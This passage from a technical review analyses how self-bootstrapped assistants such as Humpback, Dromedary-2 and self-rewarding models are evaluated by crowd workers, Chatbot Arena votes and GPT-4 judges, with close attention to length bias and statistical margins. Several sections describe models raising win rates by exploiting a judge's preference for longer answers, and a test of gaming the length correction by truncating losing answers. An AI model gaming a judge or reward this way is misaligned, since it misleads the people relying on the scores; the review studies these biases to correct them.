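Workers who miss a confident error in an imitation model's response will also miss one in Humpback's. Tuning on self-generated data also seems likely to improve style much more than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues' view of tuning is close to Zhou and colleagues' Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

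A self-bootstrapped model can acquire an assistant's tone without ChatGPT's conversations. Humpback learned it from the Open Assistant examples and the scoring rubric. But a polished answer can still be wrong, as in one case that Li and colleagues present as an improvement in mathematical reasoning. The task is to find the average speed of a runner who covers a 3-mile course twice, in 20 and 25 minutes. The model trained only on the human examples left out the second lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Humpback correctly added up 6 miles and 45 minutes, but made a mistake in the division and answered 13.33 miles per hour. The correct answer is 8, so Humpback's answer was further off even though its reasoning was better.

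The finding about lost factual accuracy applies less well to self-bootstrapped models. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers can teach it to guess, because those answers include facts it hasn't learned. This should happen less when a model generates its own training responses, as GPT-3 did for Self-Instruct, since they draw on what the model has already learned. Humpback is an intermediate case, because its training responses are human web text, which may well contain facts that LLaMA had never learned.

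The comparison with ChatGPT was also unusual because the imitation models had copied ChatGPT itself. This probably increased the number of ties, since responses with the same layout, length and tone are harder to tell apart. Humpback and LIMA did not learn from the models they were compared with, so a tie between Humpback and Claude would be less likely to come from copied style.

### Answers with planted errors

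Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested directly whether raters notice mistakes. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct, and others contained invented facts or imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer came in lengths of about 100 and about 50 words. They checked all the answers by hand and edited those where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

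The errors were sometimes obvious. One answer with major errors recommends dealing with stress by drinking 10 cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every version with every other in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons, and 377 workers on Mechanical Turk judged them. Another 20 people, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. The researchers call this group experts, though they were experts in English more than in the subjects of the questions. From the choices, Wu and Aji calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If version A has rating *R*ₐ and version B has rating *R*ᵦ, the expected score of A is

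*E*ₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a tie counts one half. All versions start near 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
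| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among the long answers, the crowd's ratings give the correct version an expected score of only 59% against the one with several major errors, while the experts' ratings give it 83%. Length affected the crowd's ratings more than correctness did. The crowd rated a correct answer 121 points lower when it was short, but rated a long answer only 66 points lower when it had several major errors. Against a correct short answer, a long answer with major errors had an expected score of 58% with the crowd and 31% with the experts.

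Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so each rating has a margin of error of roughly 100 points. That margin is too small to explain the 270-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors. Experts, too, favored longer answers, giving a correct long answer an expected score of 68% against a correct short one. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since 100 words can contain more useful advice than 50.

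Crowd workers judged accuracy poorly even when asked about it separately from helpfulness and language. In Wu and Aji's study, short answers with major errors still got an accuracy rating of 955, against 963 for correct short answers. Wu and Aji advise researchers to stop using crowd workers for such evaluations. That may go too far, because their workers took no screening test like Humpback's. But these workers had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 99% success rate, a better record than Li and colleagues required. A good record evidently doesn't ensure careful reading, which is a strong argument for testing applicants as Li and colleagues did.

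Inattentive raters also pull every comparison towards a draw. Suppose careful readers would prefer one model on 80% of prompts. If half the raters chose at random, its share would fall to 65%. Such noise can make unequal models look equal, so it casts less doubt on Humpback's win over LIMA than on the finding that an imitation model roughly matches ChatGPT. A shared preference for long answers, however, could produce a win by itself.

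### Votes by the people who asked

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own questions, so unlike the participants in these studies, they don't have to imagine needing the answer. They see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Does style matter?*, by the site's operator LMSYS, examines how much the votes depend on presentation, using the leaderboard as it stood in 2024.

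The leaderboard comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each assistant a strength *β* and uses the difference between two strengths to predict who wins. The researchers added terms for style, so that

P(A beats B) = σ(*β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ + *γ*·*z*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The list *z* contains the differences in style between the two responses, and *γ* contains the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is

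(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which they then put on a common scale with the other features. Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference, and 520 against 500 as a very small one. The other features were the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. Without length in the calculation, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because responses with lists tend to be long.

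The correction changed some ranks considerably. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top-ranked model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. So style could decide the order of models that were close together, but it did not determine the whole ranking.

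LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and may overcorrect. Solving a reasoning problem step by step can make a response both longer and more accurate, and the model may then attribute to length some votes that the response won for its accuracy. LMSYS says it hopes to run randomized trials that vary length and formatting, which would separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. Neither the votes nor the correction measures whether a response is true.

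An effect of this size would matter in LIMA's closest comparisons. If ties count as half a win, LIMA took 54.5% against text-davinci-003, slightly less than the 56% that extra length alone might bring on Chatbot Arena. Zhou and colleagues removed Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters from LIMA's training data, so LIMA probably learned to write fairly long responses. They do not report how its test responses compared in length with its rivals', so readers cannot tell how much of the lead came from length.

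## Win rates judged by GPT-4

Crowd workers are slow and expensive, so many developers of self-bootstrapped assistants have asked GPT-4 to compare responses instead. Humpback's best-known result, a win rate of 83.7% compared with LIMA's 62.7%, comes from AlpacaEval, a test that researchers at Stanford released in 2023. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 verdicts from GPT-4 took 24 minutes and cost $13.60, while the same number from crowd workers took about ten hours of work and cost $300.

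### From 805 prompts to a win rate

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the prompts together from five existing test sets.

| Source | Prompts | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (the 252 instructions described above) | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% |
| Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna, a chatbot distilled from ChatGPT | 80 | 10% |

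The prompts are a substitute for real requests from visitors to a public demonstration of Alpaca, which could not be published for privacy reasons. They come from a mixture of public sources, chosen because it ranked models in nearly the same order as the real requests did. Most are simple, such as a request for help with handwriting or for Martin Luther King's most famous speech as a rap song. According to the documentation, the prompts may not represent advanced uses, which probably makes the best commercial models look closer to the open ones than they are.

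The tested model writes one response to each prompt, and the software pairs it with a stored response from the reference model, text-davinci-003. The software puts the two in random order, because a judge may favour whichever it reads first, and asks GPT-4 to rank them. GPT-4 runs at temperature 0, so it always chooses its most likely output. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a pair of identical responses as 0.5. The win rate is the average over all 805 prompts. Because GPT-4 has to rank one response above the other, the ties that complicated LIMA's results with crowd workers are rare.

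A model can lose most of its comparisons and still be useful much of the time, because a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning response was. On AlpacaEval's leaderboard, text-davinci-001, the model that Self-Instruct nearly matched, has a win rate of 15.2% against text-davinci-003. Yet Wang and colleagues' rater found 68.7% of text-davinci-001's responses acceptable, compared with 88.1% for text-davinci-003.

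To check GPT-4's judgments, the developers had four crowd workers judge each of about 650 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three workers on 69.2% of the pairs, and the fourth worker agreed with that majority on 65.7%. GPT-4 is therefore at least as good as a single crowd worker at predicting what other crowd workers will prefer. However, the developers noticed that these workers often favoured style over factual accuracy, so predicting their preferences doesn't make GPT-4's judgments correct.

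GPT-4 is also more consistent than the workers. Its verdicts differed from its own usual verdict 14.6% of the time, while individual workers' verdicts differed from the majority's 34.3% of the time. A less noisy judge produces win rates further from 50%. This may be one reason LIMA scored 62.7% against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval but only 54.5% with Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers, counting ties as half, although the prompts also differed.

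### Humpback against its rivals

The table shows the most relevant results from Li and colleagues, with standard errors calculated from the formula for a win rate. For Guanaco 65B, AlpacaEval's leaderboard gives the same standard error, 1.6 points.

| Model | Human-annotated examples | Win rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback 65B | 3,200 | 83.71% | 1.3 |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.80% | 1.6 |
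| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70% | 1.7 |
| Humpback 70B | 3,200 | 87.94% | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million | 92.66% | 0.9 |
| Claude | not public | 88.39% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 95.28% | 0.7 |

Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain Humpback's lead over LIMA, as shown earlier, or its lead of 11.9 points over Guanaco, which is nearly six times the standard error. The leads must come from better responses, from GPT-4's biases as a judge, or from conditions that favoured Humpback. Humpback and LIMA differed in training data and supervision, and GPT-4's preference for longer responses may also have contributed to the leads.

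At 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 Chat had a win rate 4.7 points higher than Li and colleagues' model, with a margin of error of 2.9. Both were built on the same Llama 2 base model. Li and colleagues conclude that their models outperform all other non-distilled models on the leaderboard, but their own table lists Llama 2 Chat as non-distilled. Their claim holds for the models built on the original LLaMA.

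Near the top of the scale, a gap of a few points in win rate is larger than it looks. Humpback 70B lost on about 97 of the 805 prompts and Llama 2 Chat on about 59, so Humpback lost 1.6 times as often. Humpback still came fairly close on this test to Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF and needed more than 400 times as many human annotations.

### The system prompt

Developers can also change a model's score by changing the system prompt, the text placed before each request. In Humpback's training data, Li and colleagues labelled the Open Assistant examples with the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." and the pairs made from web pages with "Answer with knowledge from web search." They then tested the model with different combinations of these sentences.

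| System prompts in training | System prompt in the test | Win rate ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each kind of data | Both sentences | 66.47% ± 3.04 |
| A different one for each kind of data | "AI Assistant" sentence only | 62.69% ± 3.06 |
| A different one for each kind of data | None | 62.70% ± 3.07 |
| None | None | 59.96% ± 3.09 |

Adding the sentence about web search raised the win rate by 3.8 points without any change to the training. Li and colleagues call the combined prompt better, which is a little surprising because the model never saw the two sentences together in training. But the difference could easily be luck. Standard errors of about 3 points imply a test of about 250 prompts, consistent with the 256 set aside for development. If the verdict changed on 30% of these prompts, the margin of error for the difference is 6.8 points.

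A real effect of this size would still matter in close comparisons, because it would be nearly as large as Llama 2 Chat's lead over Humpback 70B. It would be far too small to explain Humpback's lead over LIMA. Developers who try several system prompts on their own model but only one on its rivals give their model an advantage.

Choosing the highest of several scores tends to overstate the win rate, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If three system prompts worked equally well and the test had about 250 prompts, the highest score would exceed the true win rate by about 2 points on average. Li and colleagues took a sensible precaution against this by choosing development prompts that were not in AlpacaEval. If they used those to settle on a system prompt, this luck did not inflate the 83.71%.

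### Training and test prompts from Open Assistant

Humpback's 3,200 human-written examples came from Open Assistant, as did 188 of AlpacaEval's prompts. The test prompts came from a separate part of the collection, so Humpback may not have been trained on any of them. But the same community of volunteers wrote both, and its members probably ask similar kinds of questions and like similar kinds of answers. LIMA's training data included nothing from Open Assistant.

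This familiarity can explain only a small part of the 21-point gap between Humpback and LIMA. The Open Assistant prompts make up 23% of the test, so an advantage of 20 points on them would add 4.7 points to the overall win rate. For familiarity to explain the whole gap, Humpback would have to lead LIMA by 90 points on these prompts and have no lead on the rest.

Guanaco provides a useful check because it was trained on 9,000 examples from Open Assistant. It had at least as much opportunity as Humpback to learn what these volunteers ask, yet it finished 12 points behind. Breaking down the win rates by prompt source would settle the matter without new verdicts from GPT-4.

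### Counting improved answers

Li and colleagues also compared Humpback with the seed model, which they had trained only on the human-written examples, to show what the self-generated data had added. They found that the new data improved the response on 41 of 251 prompts. Of those 41, 15 asked for information, 15 for advice, 6 for a piece of writing and 2 for a recipe, and 3 required reasoning.

The earlier problem about the runner's average speed is one of the paper's examples of an improved answer, although both models got it wrong. The seed model answered 4 miles per hour and Humpback answered 13.33, but the correct answer is 6 / 0.75 = 8. Humpback tried to divide 6 miles by 45 minutes, which gives 0.133 miles per minute. It then seems to have multiplied this by 100 instead of 60.

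The 41 improvements are prompts on which the seed model failed to beat the baseline and Humpback succeeded. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a wrong answer can count as an improvement. If the runner question is one of the three reasoning prompts, as seems likely, the judge preferred a response that ended in 13.33 miles per hour to the baseline's. The baseline may have been wrong as well, and a win rate doesn't show whether the answers being compared were good or bad.

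The count of 41 also covers only one direction, since Li and colleagues do not report how often the seed model won and Humpback did not. Suppose two equally good models each beat the baseline on 65% of prompts, and their successes are independent. The first would fail where the second succeeds on about 57 of the 251 prompts (0.35 × 0.65, or about 23%), and the reverse would happen just as often. Real models tend to succeed on the same prompts, which lowers the number, but two equally good models could still produce 41 such cases.

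The paper's experiments on the amount of data give better evidence that the self-generated data helped. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the win rate rose steadily as Li and colleagues added more of the pairs the model had rated highly. They found a further gain at 65 billion parameters.

### Dromedary and Dromedary-2

GPT-4 also judged the helpfulness of Dromedary, an assistant built from LLaMA 65B with fewer than 300 lines of human annotation. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* reports a comparison on the 80 Vicuna questions, which GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 rated the responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary did better than text-davinci-003 and Alpaca, but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna.

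With 80 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 11 points, so this test could establish only large differences. In its makers' breakdown by category, Dromedary did relatively well on estimation, coding and mathematics, and fell behind ChatGPT on knowledge, role-play and writing. Each category has only about ten questions, so these patterns are suggestive at most.

The same paper includes a multiple-choice test of helpfulness from HHH Eval, in which a model picks the better of two answers. Dromedary and ChatGPT both scored 0.85, but this is weak evidence that they are equally helpful, because LLaMA scored 0.83 before any tuning. The test has only about 50 helpfulness questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Recognizing a helpful answer is also easier than writing one, so an untuned base model that scores well may still be of little use to someone who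 asks it a question.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dromedary-2, an assistant built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. The researchers wrote six example responses and 31 principles, such as a requirement to be concise. The model compared pairs of its own responses according to these principles. The researchers trained a reward model on its choices and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

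The main comparison was with Llama 2 Chat, on two tests in which GPT-4 judged the responses. MT-Bench includes a follow-up question and scores each response out of 10, while AlpacaEval uses single prompts and compares each response with text-davinci-003's.

| Test | Dromedary-2 70B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, overall | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| MT-Bench, first response | 7.77 | 7.04 |
| MT-Bench, response to the follow-up | 6.96 | 6.73 |
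| AlpacaEval | 88.32% | 92.66% |

Dromedary-2 scores higher than Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench but lower on AlpacaEval. Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that Dromedary-2 "significantly surpasses" Llama 2 Chat on various benchmarks, and say in an appendix that it slightly underperforms on AlpacaEval. Llama 2 Chat's lead there is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The MT-Bench scores are reported without standard errors. Whether Dromedary-2 beats an assistant trained with RLHF therefore depends on which questions the test uses and how GPT-4 scores the answers.

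Dromedary-2 and Humpback 70B have nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval, at 88.32% and 87.94%. They were trained from the same base model with quite different methods, and both score between 4 and 5 points below Llama 2 Chat. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a modest shortfall against RLHF than either would be alone, at least for the kind of response that GPT-4 prefers.

Dromedary-2 also relied on more human labour than the six demonstrations and zero preference annotations that Sun and colleagues list. They first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had published. Because they collected no new preferences for their own model, their method saves labour for anyone who can use Anthropic's data, but the result is weaker evidence that a model can become a good assistant without large amounts of human feedback.

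Neither Dromedary paper includes a human evaluation of helpfulness, which both leave to future work. The claims about how these assistants compare in open-ended conversation therefore depend entirely on GPT-4's judgement.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

More recent developers mostly use AlpacaEval 2.0, which keeps the original prompts but replaces both the reference model and the judge with GPT-4 Turbo. The software now scores each prompt by the probability the judge assigns to the tested model's response being the better one, instead of always counting a full win or loss. A 60% probability, for example, adds 0.6 to the total. AlpacaEval 2.0 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in response length.

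These changes make scores from different years impossible to compare directly, as the table shows.

| Assistant | Year | Judge model | Reference model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback 70B | 2023 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | 87.9%, win rate |
| Dromedary-2 70B | 2023 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | 88.3%, win rate |
| Gemma-2-9B with SAO | 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 66.0%, win rate |
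| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with G-Zero | 2026 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4 Turbo | 27.9%, length-controlled win rate |

The last row comes from *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In this method, one model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question with and without the hint. The second model then learns to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. The first model earns a reward when its hint makes the second model assign a much lower probability to the unaided answer, which encourages the first model to find questions where a hint makes a difference.

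G-Zero uses no judge model in training. This is an advantage for evaluation because the assistant cannot have learned to please a particular judge. G-Zero replaces AlpacaEval's usual judge with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, even though the prompts and the reference model are the same.

| Starting model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
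|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.94% | 9.07% | 8.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.12% | 23.88% | 27.86% |

The paper's introduction highlights the Llama model's gain of 3.74 points, but Meta had already tuned that model to be an assistant that follows instructions. The Qwen model is the better test of whether G-Zero can create an assistant, because it was a base model. Training improved its scores on tests of mathematics and of following exact instructions, but barely changed its win rate in ordinary conversation.

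Even the Llama gain is uncertain. Huang and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. If the scores are treated as ordinary win rates on 805 prompts with independent errors, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because the models answered the same prompts and the judge gave partial scores. The gain may well be real, but all of it came in the second round, after a slight loss in the first, and another training run might not repeat it.

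Other recent projects do use a judge in training. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train one model to set difficult tasks and another to answer them. A reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scores the answers, and they keep training it as the other two models improve. Other developers had already trained the reward model to predict preferences, so it brings in outside knowledge of what people like, although they describe the method as starting from "zero data". In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) have the model write the questions, the answers and the scoring rubrics. They report improvements for both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B, on tasks that include health questions and creative writing.

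When training uses a judge, the choice of judge for testing matters more. If both judges give higher scores to a certain tone or layout, an assistant can raise its win rate by learning to produce it, whether or not people find its answers more useful. Chu and colleagues report an average advantage of 8.0 points over earlier methods on three benchmarks whose questions have no single correct answer. How large a gain in helpfulness this represents depends on who or what scored the responses and, where the score is a win rate, on the reference model.

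## How answer length changes the win rate

One of the easiest ways to raise a model's AlpacaEval score is to have it write longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested six models under three conditions: with the ordinary prompts, with a request to be as concise as possible without losing necessary information, and with the request "Answer with as much detail as possible." GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval 2.0's reference model, so its answers were compared with its own ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

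The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, scored with the ordinary prompts. Some of the increase is probably deserved, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. But users who want more detail can ask for it, so a lead is poor evidence that one assistant is better than another if adding one sentence to the prompts can create it.

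People favour longer answers too. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, always picking the longer response matches the majority choice of crowd workers on 62.2% of pairs. The GPT-4 judge matches it on 69.2%, and guessing would match it on 50%, so picking by length achieves almost two thirds of GPT-4's improvement over guessing. When two responses differed by more than 30 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time.

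The rule is much worse at ranking models. When the developers used it to rank nine models, its rank correlation with the human ranking (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. Nine models are too few for a precise figure, but GPT-4 was clearly responding to more than length. The developers originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar bias. They changed their minds when they saw on the public leaderboard that models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

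### Removing length from the score

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a fixed reference model, the predicted probability that the tested model wins on a given prompt is

P(win) = σ( *θ* + *φ* · tanh(*Δ* / *s*) + *ψ* · *γ* )

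where σ is the logistic function, as in the Chatbot Arena formula above.

The model term *θ* is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. In the length term, *Δ* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and *φ* is the weight of length for this model. The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. It equals 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer and 0.96 when it is two longer, and it never exceeds 1. In the instruction term, *γ* is the prompt's difficulty for the reference model, and *ψ* is how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. This term is useful because the reference model may be far better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others.

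Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2, *φ* is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.81), or 69%. To control for length, we set *Δ* to zero, which leaves σ(0.2), or 55%. If the answer were instead one standard deviation shorter, the predicted chance would be σ(−0.41), or 40%, and length control would raise it to the same 55%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 prompts.

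Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the models together, and then fit the other three numbers separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change existing scores.

They also tried to prevent people from exploiting the correction. Someone could cut a model's worst answers down to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

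### How much the correction changes

The table shows the verbosity experiment before and after length control.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
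| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Correcting for length shrinks the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminates Mixtral's. It has much less effect on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and on Claude 2.1, whose range falls only from 15 points to 12. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to each model's average score, which makes the improvement look more uniform because the corrected scores are mostly higher. The remaining spread may be leftover length bias, or the concise answers may really have been worse.

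Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues tested this increase with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, and got a p-value of 0.07. That is decent evidence of an improvement, though it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. LMSYS found that Arena voters also like long answers, so a close match with their ranking doesn't prove that the score is free of length bias. The closer match probably means that GPT-4 Turbo preferred long answers more strongly than the voters did.

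Correcting for answer length can reverse the order of two models. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the reference model, and the correction raised Opus's score from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Snorkel's model went from 6 points ahead of Opus to 10 points behind, and both gaps are larger than the sampling error.

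Length control also reverses the order of Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 Chat 70B, the RLHF assistant that scored higher than Humpback and Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval. In the July 2024 leaderboard reproduced in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, Llama 2 Chat had the higher raw win rate, 13.9% to 12.7%, but Vicuna led by 17.6% to 14.7% with length control. Each gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so neither establishes which model is better. The difference between the two corrections is more informative. Vicuna gained 4.9 points and Llama 2 Chat only 0.8, presumably because Llama 2 Chat's answers were already nearly as long as the reference model's. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives average lengths of 296 words for Llama 2 Chat and 324 for the reference model.

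### Humpback's longer training data

Humpback's win rate of 83.7% is not corrected for length, and its training probably made its answers longer. The web responses that Li and colleagues selected averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the human-written examples they started from. Length may therefore account for some of Humpback's improvement over the seed model. LIMA was also trained on long answers, so it is less clear that length gave Humpback an advantage over LIMA.

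The verbosity experiment gives a rough idea of how much length could explain. A one-point difference in win rate means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so the comparison works better in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Humpback's 83.7% corresponds to 1.64 and LIMA's 62.7% to 0.52, a gap of 1.12. Asking for as much detail as possible raised the six models' log-odds by 0.11 to 0.59. To explain the whole gap, extra length would have had to raise Humpback's log-odds by almost twice as much as it raised those of GPT-4 Turbo, which gained the most.

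Humpback leads Guanaco 65B by 0.70, so answer length could explain most of the gap. These estimates are crude because Humpback's test used an older judge and a different reference model. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, some changes in version 2.0 unexpectedly reduced the judge's length bias, so length may have mattered more in the older test.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Yuan and colleagues list raw win rates of 10.1% for Humpback 70B, 13.9% for Llama 2 Chat 70B and 6.9% for Guanaco 65B, the same order as in the older version. Llama 2 Chat's lead over Humpback could disappear under length control. If length control raised Humpback's score as much as it raised Vicuna's, Humpback and Llama 2 Chat would be level at about 15%. Whether it would depends on how long Humpback's answers were. The shortfall against RLHF on both versions of the test might therefore be partly due to answer length.

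### The self-rewarding model

Length matters most for the self-rewarding model, because its answers got longer with every round of training. Yuan and colleagues first tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of grading. The tuned model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. Yuan and colleagues paired the responses with the highest and lowest average grades and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They then repeated the procedure with the improved model.

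| Model | Self-graded pairs added | Raw win rate | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | None | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| Round 2 | 3,964 | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| Round 3 | 6,942 | 20.44% | 2,552 |

The lengths are presumably in characters, AlpacaEval's unit. The win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long. Length alone could produce a gain of this size, since Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for detailed answers instead of brief ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed and that its effect needs more study.

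Self-grading can also make the problem worse over time. If a model gives longer responses slightly higher grades, the preferred responses in its training pairs will tend to be longer, and the next model will write more. The grading instructions reserve the top mark for answers without unnecessary information, but they also reward comprehensive answers.

Yuan and colleagues' claim that their self-rewarding model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an older GPT-4 would probably not hold after correcting for answer length. Their paper gives no length-controlled score because it appeared two months before AlpacaEval introduced the correction. Under the correction, Claude 2 rose from 17.2% to 28.2% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%, because both wrote answers little more than half as long as the reference model's. Klu lists Gemini Pro at 24.4%. The self-rewarding model's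 answers were longer than the reference model's, so the correction would most likely lower its score of 20.4%. Two models with answers of similar length, Snorkel's and one from Contextual AI, lost 4.9 and 3.5 points.

The training may still have helped. Yuan and colleagues compared each round's model with one tuned only on the human-written examples, in a blind test with 50 prompts. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair of answers, and models from later rounds won by larger margins. These results agree with GPT-4's verdicts, although the human judges may have liked the longer answers for the same reasons that GPT-4 did.

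Later experiments with length control give better evidence. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applies self-rewarding training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing the shorter response when two grades are close. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5% with this training, and to 39.4% when the model also learned to judge its own judgments. Self-grading can therefore improve a model's answers beyond making them longer, at least if the model has already been trained as an assistant.

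Training a model on its own judgments doesn't always improve it, and the raw score can hide part of the decline. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model that judged its own answers had length-controlled scores of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds. In the last round, the length-controlled score fell by 4.9 points, but the raw score fell by only 2.6. The researchers reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline.

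*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which a separate reward model graded the answers. Without a penalty for length, the answers grew to about 5,600 characters by the third round, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate kept rising, but the length-controlled rate was only 12%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate reached 50.5%. Self-rewarding methods have since begun to use such penalties. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for instance, adds one from the second or third round, depending on the model, and uses both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

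### When a longer answer is a better answer

Length control can also remove too much. If a longer answer wins because it contains something the user needed, the extra length is part of what made it good. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate useful content from mere length. They propose that the quality a judge perceives in a response has two parts:

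*Q* ∝ *D* + *H*

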